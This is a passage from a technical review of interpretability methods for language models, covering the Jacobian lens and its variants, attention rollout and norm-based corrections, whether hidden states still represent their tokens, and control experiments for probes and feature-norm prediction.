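For real models, Yan and colleagues identify two sources of error when the J-lens is used to approximate f. A linear map cannot fully reproduce a nonlinear function, and the average Jacobian differs from the best linear fit when hidden states are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, and they suggest that the larger errors in early layers explain the poor readouts there. But a large error doesn't necessarily mean that the lens reads the hidden state badly, because a lens that leaves out what the later layers compute should predict the final state poorly.

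The theorem would weaken the claim that the J-lens is causal if its assumptions held. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Their objection is to Yan and colleagues' explanation of the J-lens, but it also supports the claim that the J-lens differs from regression. In the switch example, the two differ only because x is not Gaussian.

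The theorem also assumes that the output depends on h alone, although later layers read other positions too. Suppose the final layer copies "Mars" from an earlier position, and h tends to contain "red" in the same texts. A regression would link "red" to "Mars", but the Jacobian would not, because it holds the other position fixed while changing h. This difference remains even if every quantity is Gaussian.

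To extend the J-lens to words that span several tokens, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" from the average hidden state just before each word, adjusted for the overall mean and covariance. Under roughly the same Gaussian assumptions, the formula above implies that this lens should be similar to the J-lens, but it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. This suggests that averaging derivatives avoids some of the errors of regression in practice, although the comparison isn't exact because the template lens is based only on the next word.

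The J-lens is causal in a limited sense, because it measures the average effect of very small changes, and a large change on a particular prompt may have a different effect. Interventions test the effects of larger changes directly. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, removing or swapping J-lens vectors changed the output more than doing the same with the other lenses' vectors.

### Which positions contribute to the average

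The J-lens also differs from the other two lenses in counting effects on later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has probably retrieved "basketball" by the token "Jordan", according to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come up later. The review points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the present position scored only slightly higher than the logit lens on the pass@k test, so effects on later positions explain most of the J-lens's gain. However, Gurnee and colleagues found the restricted version visibly better in earlier layers. The pass@k test may miss this difference because it accepts a hit at any layer.

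Yan and colleagues measured how much each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B contributes by taking the squared size of its Jacobian. They found that a small minority of pairs account for most of the total. Many of these pairs connect a position to its own output. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using 200 texts. The table gives averages over the six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used. The next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last layer, in which the lens's top token is the actual next token. The concept score is the number of combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept is in the lens's top ten tokens.

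| Pairs used | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Present position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping the strongest 10% or 20% of pairs improved the average concept score by almost a fifth, although the score for multi-step questions fell slightly. A lens also scores higher on concepts if it lists the concept everywhere, including at positions where the text so far is not enough to infer it. A count of how often the concepts appeared on unrelated prompts would make the improvement more convincing.

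The present position alone gives 91% of the full lens's concept score. This need not contradict the review, because the two results measure different things. Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens, so their table doesn't show how much of the J-lens's advantage over it comes from later positions.

### What averaging removes

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow and colleagues analyse which directions survive the averaging. They use a version of the lens that includes only later positions. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

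`length of J_l v = strength × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts`

Strength is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The two consistency factors range from 0 to 1 and fall when the effects point in different directions. If a change along v raises the score of "hot" in half of all texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect on that score is zero, however strong the effect is in each text.

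The lens should therefore be good at finding a document's topic, because the topic affects many later words in much the same way. It should have trouble with grammatical information that changes from word to word, or a concept whose role depends on context. How strongly and consistently a direction affects later words is also unrelated to how much activations vary along it, which fits the J-space's small share of the variance.

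In four open models, the directions that the J-lens amplified most were also the strongest and most consistent on text not used to compute them. This is partly guaranteed, because under the formula the lens picks out directions for which the product of the three is large. Testing on new text shows that the directions don't depend on the particular sample.

Ostrow and colleagues ran a stricter test on small transformers trained on artificial sequences governed by three hidden variables. They controlled how long each variable persisted and how quickly it changed, and predicted how the lens would rank the three. The predictions were right in nearly every run. They also describe a modified average that picks out information changing at a chosen rate from one position to the next, which might allow a lens to read grammar. So far, the only evidence that this average works comes from these small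 models.

### Results on other models

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B using a lens built from 25 prompts. The results for several languages and for misspellings replicated. The scores for evocative passages looked poor, but the review counts them as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words often ranked high.

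For multi-step questions, swapping the J-lens vector of the intermediate concept seemed to work at first, but swapping the vector of the final answer worked better every time. The review suggests that Qwen could answer only easy questions, which involve pairs with closely related vectors, such as "France" and "Paris". The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which the review says may be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. The core finding seems to hold outside Claude, but some of its most striking examples are not yet well supported in other models.

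In a test on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The J-lens also came last at this task on Claude, so this result is weak evidence about how well it reads intermediate concepts. Its worse performance at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead is more worrying, because that task should have suited it. However, GPT-2 is a favourable case for the logit lens, and both models are tiny by current standards. The J-lens may need larger models, or models whose layers differ more in their coordinates, to do well.

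The GPT-2 test also produced a misleadingly good result. Setting all but the largest 1% of the J-lens matrix's entries to zero made the lens score better on ranks than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But its top tokens were now commas, spaces and other filler, and only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well on ranks by always listing them.

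Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied models that use the same layers repeatedly. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, runs the text through its 48 layers four times. Wang and Reid treated each repetition as a new set of layers and tested whether the average Jacobian preserved a concept from one layer to another. The concept was Italy, from a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot".

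In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, "Italy" was still readable after the Jacobian carried the hidden state across 39 layers. In Ouro, which runs through its layers repeatedly, the concept remained readable when the Jacobian carried the state within one run but not from one run to the next, even though Wang and Reid confirmed that it was present at both ends. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each run decodable as a prediction. The next run then converts that state back into its own format nonlinearly, which an average Jacobian can't capture.

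As a result, a lens aimed at Ouro's final output listed only punctuation for the first three runs. Lenses aimed at the end of each run listed meaningful concepts from the second run on. An uninformative readout can therefore mean that the lens has the wrong target. This could also explain the noisy readouts from the early layers of ordinary models, which are furthest from the output.

### The R-lens and the early layers

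*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests this by calculating the derivatives differently. Its R-lens uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The rules don't change the model's forward pass and add almost no computation.

One rule treats the number that a normalisation step divides by as a constant. Without this rule, the derivative along the vector's own direction is almost zero, because making a vector longer doesn't change its normalised form. Another rule treats the factor by which the MLP's nonlinear function scales each number as a constant.

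The last rule concerns MLPs that multiply two numbers. Suppose these are 3 and 4, so the output is 12. The derivative is 4 with respect to the first number and 3 with respect to the second. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives 24, twice the actual output. The R-lens halves both derivatives so that the sum is 12.

The R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens in all the models tested except two, each the smallest of its type. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. At the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't list it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

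*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* concludes that early layers clearly contain concepts that people can read as words. The readouts do show that these layers contain more than the J-lens suggests. But "sushi" and "Japan" are strongly associated in ordinary text, so a readout of "Japan" after two layers might reflect that association rather than a step in answering the question. Arithmetic would be a better test, but the R-lens evaluation doesn't include it.

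The main theoretical argument for the J-lens also does not apply to the R-lens, because under the altered rules the R-lens matrix no longer measures the effect of a small change to the hidden state. The claim that R-lens directions matter to the model therefore depends on interventions. In most of the models, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept reduced accuracy on 30 multi-step questions more than removing the J-lens direction did.

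### Concepts that need more than one token

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can't list a concept whose name is several tokens long. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario involving blackmail, the J-lens listed the fragment "black". For "photosynthesis", it listed "phot". A reader who doesn't already suspect the concept could easily miss it.

The vocabulary therefore affects which concepts researchers can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" that appeared in the J-lens after puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. An English-based vocabulary might have no single token for such an idea, even if the model represents it.

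The template lens can list whole words. In a test on multi-step questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, its success rate stayed about the same as the concepts got longer, while the J-lens's fell sharply. But researchers have to choose its words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the J-lens, it gives only a list, so someone who reads "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell from it how the model relates them.

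Other methods describe a hidden state in sentences. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies the hidden state into a second run that prompts the model to describe it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) outlines LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe hidden states. Natural Language Autoencoders train two models together. One describes the hidden state, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone.

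Sentences can express relations that a list of tokens can't, but they also make false readings harder to spot, because a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything. In an autoencoder, the two models may also learn a code in which untrue text helps with the reconstruction.

Gurnee and colleagues also built an "oracle lens" to read out phrases that aren't on a predefined list. The oracle writes short phrases, and a separate model that was trained beforehand and frozen converts them into vectors. Training rewards phrases whose vectors add up to something close to the hidden state. Because the frozen model can't adapt to what the oracle writes, the researchers suspect that this method invents less content than Natural Language Autoencoders do. On faulty code, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which correctly identifies the bug. However, its phrases account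 for only 31% of the hidden states' variance on average, after rescaling, and Gurnee and colleagues report that Natural Language Autoencoders reconstruct hidden states considerably more accurately.

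## Whether the vector at a position still stands for its token

Researchers who read attention maps usually rely on the position reading, in which each vector still stands for its input token. They therefore assume part of the answer to what a hidden state contains, a question other researchers investigate with lenses.

The best-known maps come from BERT, which, unlike GPT-2 or Llama, attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a simple grammar parser. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. A head in layer 5 linked mentions of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close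 to the 69% of a rule-based program.

Results were worse for other relations. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beat the fixed-distance baseline (70.4% against 70.2%), and no single head did well at grammar as a whole. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores slightly, but not enough to explain the 47-point gap for direct objects.

Strictly, these accuracies concern positions, since the head attends from the object's position to the verb's position. Clark and colleagues go further and treat the positions as words, defining an attention weight as "how much a particular word will be weighted" in computing the next representation. But by layer 8, the head is comparing vectors that seven layers have already rewritten.

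The vector at a position can still stand for its token in three senses: the token can be recovered from the vector, much of the vector comes from the token, or later layers still use the token's information. A vector can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose a hidden state is (0.1, 5), where the first number encodes the token and the second comes from the context. The token accounts for about 2% of the sum, but the first number is enough to recover it exactly. If no later layer reads the first number, the model doesn't use that information.

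### Recovering tokens from BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, list Clark and colleagues' study among a dozen that assume, without justification, that the vector at a position still stands for its token. To test the assumption, they ran BERT on 408 examples, containing 21,723 tokens, from a collection of paraphrases. For each of the 12 layers, they trained a map that converts a hidden state back into the vector its position started with. They counted a success when the starting vector nearest to the map's output, among those in the same example, belonged to the right position. Guessing at random would succeed 1.7% of the time.

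Without any trained map, hidden states stayed close to their starting vectors up to layer 4, and the lookup's success rate then fell steadily. With a linear map, the lookup still succeeded for 93% of tokens at the last layer. A small neural network did no better than the linear map when both used cosine similarity. Matching by straight-line distance worked less well, so the direction of a hidden state seems to carry most of the token's identity.

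A map trained on layer 1 fell below 70% on the last two layers. A map trained on layer 12 scored 94% there and did even better on most earlier layers. Some of the directions that identify the token in early layers must therefore stop identifying it later, while most of the directions that identify it at the end did so from the beginning.

One weakness of the test is that BERT's starting vectors also encode position. Each is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and an embedding that marks the text segment. No two positions in an example share a position embedding, so a map that recovered only the position would find the right vector every time. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, but some may remain. The lookup also chooses among only about 58 candidates instead of a vocabulary of roughly 30,000.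 The 93% is therefore good evidence that a position's vector stays linked to that position, but weaker evidence that it preserves the word.

### How much of the vector comes from the token

Brunner and colleagues also measured how sensitive each hidden state is to each input token. If x_i is the starting vector at position i and h_j the hidden state at position j, token i's share of h_j is

`share of i in j = ‖∂h_j/∂x_i‖ / sum over k of ‖∂h_j/∂x_k‖`

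The table shows the results for a position's own token.

| After layer | Median share of own token | Positions where own token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 82% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 70% |

By the last layer, almost 90% of the measured influence on a position's vector comes from other tokens, but usually no single one of them has as much influence as the position's own token. With 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, and the position's own token still has about six times that. Vectors for nouns, verbs and adjectives retain more influence from their own tokens than vectors for words like "the" and "of" do.

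The shares probably overstate the influence of context because the formula adds up the sizes of the effects and ignores their directions. Dozens of small effects that would cancel out in the hidden state still count in full. The derivatives also describe only small changes to the input, as they do in the Jacobian lens.

### Attention rollout

If hidden states are mixtures, an attention weight in a deep layer refers to a mixture too. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such weights back to the input. They average the attention weights over a layer's heads to get a matrix W, and mix it equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual stream:

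`A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I`

Multiplying these matrices over successive layers gives each input token's estimated share at each position.

In a model with two tokens and two layers that attends only backwards, position 1 can attend only to itself, so it remains 100% token 1. Position 2 has the attention row (0.6, 0.4) in both layers. Rollout averages this row with (0, 1) to account for the residual stream, which gives (0.3, 0.7), so after one layer position 2 is 30% token 1 and 70% token 2. In the second layer, position 2 takes 30% from position 1 and 70% from itself. Its share of token 1 is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and its share of token 2 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Rollout therefore attributes more than half of the vector at position 2 to token 1, although each layer kept 70% of what was there.

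A third layer would raise token 1's share to 66%, and with enough layers it would approach 100% for any attention row that gives position 1 some weight. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias towards the first tokens in decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

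They tested rollout on a six-layer model without this restriction, which they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a small BERT model that classified movie reviews, they compared raw attention and rollout with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Rollout therefore helps where the prediction depends mostly on attention, as it may in a small model trained for one task, but it is not a general guide to which parts of the input matter.

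### Vector lengths and the residual stream

In BERT, attention and the residual stream contribute unequally, and the attended vectors differ in length, but rollout assumes equality in both cases. Clark and colleagues found that more than half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment. They suspected that a head attends to this token when the head's usual function does not apply.

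Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, confirmed this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, measured after the head's OV matrix transforms it. For separator tokens, weights and lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors and the head copied little. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero.

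A follow-up paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), added the residual stream and normalisation to the calculation. The table shows the average share of an attention layer's output that comes from other positions, for BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
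|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, lengths and the actual residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The difference between 48.6% and 18.8% compounds over many layers. If each of BERT's 12 layers replaced 48.6% of the vector at a position, only 0.514¹², or about 0.03%, of the original would remain in place. At 18.8% per layer, about 8% would remain. This estimate is crude because it ignores anything that returns from other positions, but the 8% is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured with gradients. Two quite different methods thus suggest that a token's original vector shrinks to about a tenth of the mixture in BERT.

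Both rollout and the norm-based corrections leave out the MLPs. An MLP brings in nothing from other positions, but it can amplify, rewrite or cancel what is already in the vector. A vector could therefore take in little from other positions and still no longer represent its token, because an MLP removed that information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of what attention passes along, not of how hidden states change.

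### Different weights, same output

Even a single layer's attention map is less informative than it looks, because different maps can produce the same output. Suppose a head outputs one number, and the transformed vectors at three positions are 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. The head attends most to the middle token in the first case and least in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same vector.

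Brunner and colleagues proved that this is normal for long inputs. Let n be the number of positions and d the number of dimensions through which the head writes. Keeping the output the same imposes at most d conditions on the n weights, and making the weights add up to 1 imposes one more. If n is greater than d + 1, the weights can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are all greater than zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 63 free directions for a 128-token passage. With 1,000 tokens there would be at least 935.

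For each input, the model computes exactly one set of attention weights from the queries and keys, so the proof does not mean that the weights are arbitrary. But infinitely many other sets of weights would leave the rest of the model's computation unchanged. This weakens the case for using the weights to explain an output, a use that researchers also dispute on other grounds.

Brunner and colleagues suggest using "effective attention", which removes the component of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this eliminated the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based results. But effective attention can misstate what each position contributed. In the three-position example it is (0, 0.2, 0.4), which would mean the second position contributed 0.2 of the output and the third 0.8. The head actually added 0.5 from each, which is what weight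 times vector length gives.

### Models that predict the next token

Preserving the input helps BERT with its training task in a way that it doesn't help GPT-2 or Llama. BERT is trained to restore the original text, and since most input tokens are already correct, the right output at most positions is the input token itself. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama have to output the next token instead.

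Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, isolated this difference by training the same architecture on the same data with different objectives. They grouped the hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a state's cluster gives about the input token. In the next-token model, this information declined from layer to layer. In the BERT-style model, it declined too, but rose again in the top two layers. The 93% recovery from BERT's last layer may therefore be largely due to BERT's objective, and Llama may not match it.

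Newer measurements on decoder-only models show a more complicated pattern. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models to identify the input token from the entire vocabulary. This test is harder than Brunner and colleagues' lookup, and knowing the position doesn't help. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the output.

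Probe accuracy dips in the middle layers and then recovers. In a decoder-only model, earlier positions are computed without the token, so a later layer can't retrieve it from them, although it might infer a predictable word from the context. Most of the information must therefore have stayed at the position throughout, in a form that a linear probe reads badly. The dip is evidence that the token has become harder to read, not that the model has discarded it.

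A position's word is harder to identify from what attention heads write there than from the residual stream. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which covers BERT and newer decoder-only models, probes in the middle layers identified the word's dictionary form with roughly 0.6 to 0.9 accuracy from the residual stream, but only 0.2 to 0.4 from the attention output.

### Words made of several tokens

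The position reading does much worse for tokens that are pieces of a word than averages over all tokens suggest. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means anything relevant by itself, so the model has to combine them into the word, which it can do only at the last piece.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at a position and the tokens around it. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy fell sharply within the early layers. It did not fall this way at the first and middle tokens of the same names, so the drop is unlikely to be caused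 by the probes having seen too few names in training.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word. Each probe had to use one linear map for all tokens, so it would also fail if the model kept the last piece of a name but moved it to different directions. Erasure is also an unreliable sign that the model treats a sequence as a unit. Feucht and colleagues used a score based on it to extract about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles with Llama-2-7B. Just under 45% were multi-token words or names, and the method missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. With Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the extracted sequences were words or names, although others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists".

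Later work supports the idea that the model assembles words early on. The interventions in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) locate this process mainly in the early layers of every architecture studied. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which models received text split into single characters. Comparing the hidden states with the input embeddings recovered many of the whole-word tokens that the tokenizer would normally have produced, from 51% to 97% at the best layer, depending on the model and dataset. If the vector at the position of a "t" resembles the embedding for "cat", it stands for a token that is not in the input.

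### Recoverable in principle

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers almost never lose information about their input. If a model starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability 1, different prompts always produce different final hidden states at their last token.

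The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so is this function. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the function isn't zero everywhere by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making one head attend to the first token at which they differ. They then show that training by gradient descent keeps the probability of landing in the set at zero. The result fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding, and rounding can also break it.

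Among the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two were the same in any model or layer tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at one layer, so anyone who stores those states is in effect storing the user's text. SipIt starts at the first position and runs candidate tokens through the model until the result matches the observed state. It then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average.

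This result answers the question of recoverability very firmly, but it gives very little support to the view that the vector at a position still stands for its token. The theorem is that the last hidden state identifies the whole prompt, so that state is no more tied to its own token than to any other. SipIt recovers the prompt by testing candidate tokens until one matches, which requires a copy of the model and the hidden states at every position. Later layers can't do anything like this. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between the states for different prompts, so the differences could be too small for any later layer to use.

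The result also applies to exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A GPT-2 Small hidden state stored at 16-bit precision has 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. Specifying a full context of 1,024 tokens takes almost 16,000 bits, so some full-length prompts must share a state, even if nobody ever finds such a pair.

Nikolaou and colleagues correctly conclude that the information is still present when a probe fails. But the theorem doesn't settle whether a simple map, or the model itself, can get at that information. When Feucht and colleagues describe erasure, or Abdelhalim and colleagues claim that deep layers lose token identity, their claims make sense only if they are about information that is accessible in this way.

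### Whether later layers still use the token

*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Apple, approaches this question by changing the architecture. It notes that a standard transformer looks up each token only once, at the start, whereas many models supply position information again in every attention layer. The paper also reports a test that swapped similar tokens, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" or "1847" and "1851", in otherwise identical sentences. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the two hidden states stayed very close together through most of the layers.

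An MLP has trouble treating tokens differently when their states are similar. If two states are a distance δ apart and the MLP can increase distances by at most a factor of L, its outputs are at most Lδ apart. If the ideal outputs are a distance C apart, the MLP's error on at least one of them is at least (C − Lδ)/2. With δ = 0.1, L = 2 and C = 1, that error is at least 0.4.

TIDE gives every layer a fresh, context-free vector for the token at each position and lets the layer control how much of it to add. At a billion parameters, the modified model predicted tokens of every frequency better than the standard one did. This suggests that later layers can use more information about their tokens than the residual stream normally gives them. However, the lookup tables that hold these vectors also add parameters, and extra parameters tend to help whatever they store.

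The paper's claim that a distinction is permanently lost once the intermediate layers erase it is too strong. For most of its token pairs, the distance grew again in the last few layers. The text before the substituted token was identical, so the difference could have come only from that position, and the middle layers must have preserved it. Absolute distances are also hard to judge without knowing how far apart unrelated tokens are at the same layer.

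A layer may also use a position for something other than its token. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described attend to "Dursley" because that position holds a record of the word before it, "Mr". *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) examines a design that splits each hidden state in two, with one part storing context for later positions and the other predicting the next token. The storage part kept information about the previous token through its final layer, and heads in the prediction part searched it for matches. In these cases, an attention map labelled with input tokens would show the right position but mislead readers about why the head attends to it.

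A model can also stop using the vector at a token's position after a particular layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how Llama adds a number to a day of the week. Replacing the hidden state at the day's position with one from a run about a different day could change which day the model started from, but only up to about layer 17. Later replacements had no effect, apparently because a head in layer 18 had copied the day to the last position, where the model computes the answer. A probe might well still find "Friday" at its original position in layer 25, but the model no longer uses it there for this calculation.

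## Control experiments: what the methods report when the structure has been destroyed

A control experiment tests whether a probe that finds "Friday" in a hidden state, or a lens that lists "spider", would have given a similar result without the structure it is supposed to detect. Researchers remove that structure, for example by giving words random labels, and run the same analysis again. If the result stays the same, it is not evidence of the structure, though the structure may still exist.

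The choice of control matters because each one leaves something intact. Shuffling the words of a text destroys its grammar but keeps its word frequencies, so a method that responds to frequency will still detect something in the shuffled text. A method can easily do better on real text than on a control that removes too much, but even a sound method can look bad if the control removes too little.

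### Attention maps of disturbed inputs

Abdelhalim and colleagues extracted the attention weights of every head for short sentences, pairs of sentences that differed slightly in grammar, and simple prompts about relations. They drew the weights as heatmaps and as arcs between words, as earlier studies had done. These maps still appeared to show linguistic structure after shuffling, noise and position swaps.

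The paper reports no figures for this experiment, so it is hard to tell how strong the result is. A little noise would leave any map nearly unchanged. Some heads attend mainly by position, for example to the previous token, and would produce the same pattern for any words. The paper also doesn't describe a blind comparison, in which judges would try to tell the real maps from the disturbed ones.

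The result is a good reason not to judge attention maps by eye, but it doesn't refute studies that score them, such as Clark and colleagues' test of how well BERT's heads match direct objects with their verbs. Rescoring the best of those heads on shuffled sentences would show whether that head depends on grammar, even if its maps for the original and shuffled sentences looked equally convincing.

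### Predicting a word's properties from its embedding

The other half of *LLMs Explain't* concerns property inference, in which researchers train a model to predict a word's properties from its vector. The properties come from feature norms, datasets in which people list or rate what they associate with a concept. If the model predicts "bird" from the vector for "raven", researchers usually conclude that the vector contains the knowledge that a raven is a bird. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments more fully.

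The data came from three sets of norms. The McRae norms list 2,526 features for 541 nouns, and the Buchanan norms list 3,981 features for 4,436 concepts. The Binder norms rate 534 concepts on 62 dimensions, such as "taste" and "bright". A linear map with a narrow middle stage took BERT's input embeddings and predicted the features of concepts left out of its training.

For McRae and Buchanan, the score is F1@10, which is high if the top ten predictions are correct and include most of the features people listed. For Binder, it is the Spearman correlation between predicted and real ratings. To find the highest score the method could reach, the researchers predicted each set of norms from itself.

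| Dataset | Real features | Ceiling | Shuffled features | Ceiling when shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The first two ceilings are low partly because many features are rare. In the McRae norms, 67% of features belong to only one concept each, and when that concept is in the test set, the training data contain no example of the feature. The real score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best this method can do, and the higher score for McRae than for Buchanan doesn't show that BERT captures the McRae features better.

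The shuffled version gives each concept as many features as before, but chooses them at random. In Abdelhalim and colleagues' table, the shuffled scores are 40%, 33% and 41% of the real ones, which contradicts their statement that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores". The embeddings clearly predict real features better, although part of the real score may not reflect knowledge about the words.

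Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the shuffled scores to the sparsity of the data, but feature frequency may explain more. If the shuffle had made every McRae feature equally likely, ten guesses would contain about 0.05 correct features on average, for an F1 of about 0.005. The actual score is 20 times as high. Common features therefore probably stayed common, so the map could raise its score by predicting them for every word. A baseline that always predicts the ten most common features would test this.

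Another control replaced only each concept's categories. "Raven", for example, lost "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and might have gained "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building" instead. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But a large fall was unlikely, because the average concept has 13.4 features and the control changed only the categories. Scoring the categories separately would show whether the map predicts the real ones better than the false ones.

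The most effective control used the Binder norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the words for the concept and the property, so "sun" and "bright" got a 3. The correlation was 0.71, not significantly different from the 0.74 for the real ratings. The length differences are meaningless as ratings but far from random, since concepts with names of equal length have identical rankings. A map might therefore do fairly well by predicting much the same ranking for every concept, so a correlation of 0.74 is weak evidence that an embedding contains the rated properties.

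A different measure, neighbourhood accuracy, separates the real ratings from the nonsense. It is the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours in the norms that are also its neighbours in the predictions. On Binder it was 0.56 for real ratings, 0.30 for length differences and 0.19 for shuffled ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the embeddings capture which concepts are similar but that the method can't show which properties make them so. But when a small neural network replaced the linear map, neighbourhood accuracy on McRae was almost as high for length differences (0.33) as for real features (0.36).

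All these vectors come from before BERT's first layer, so the experiments bear only indirectly on hidden states in the middle of a model. The same problems would affect any study that maps hidden states to a list of properties and relies on the same scores.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

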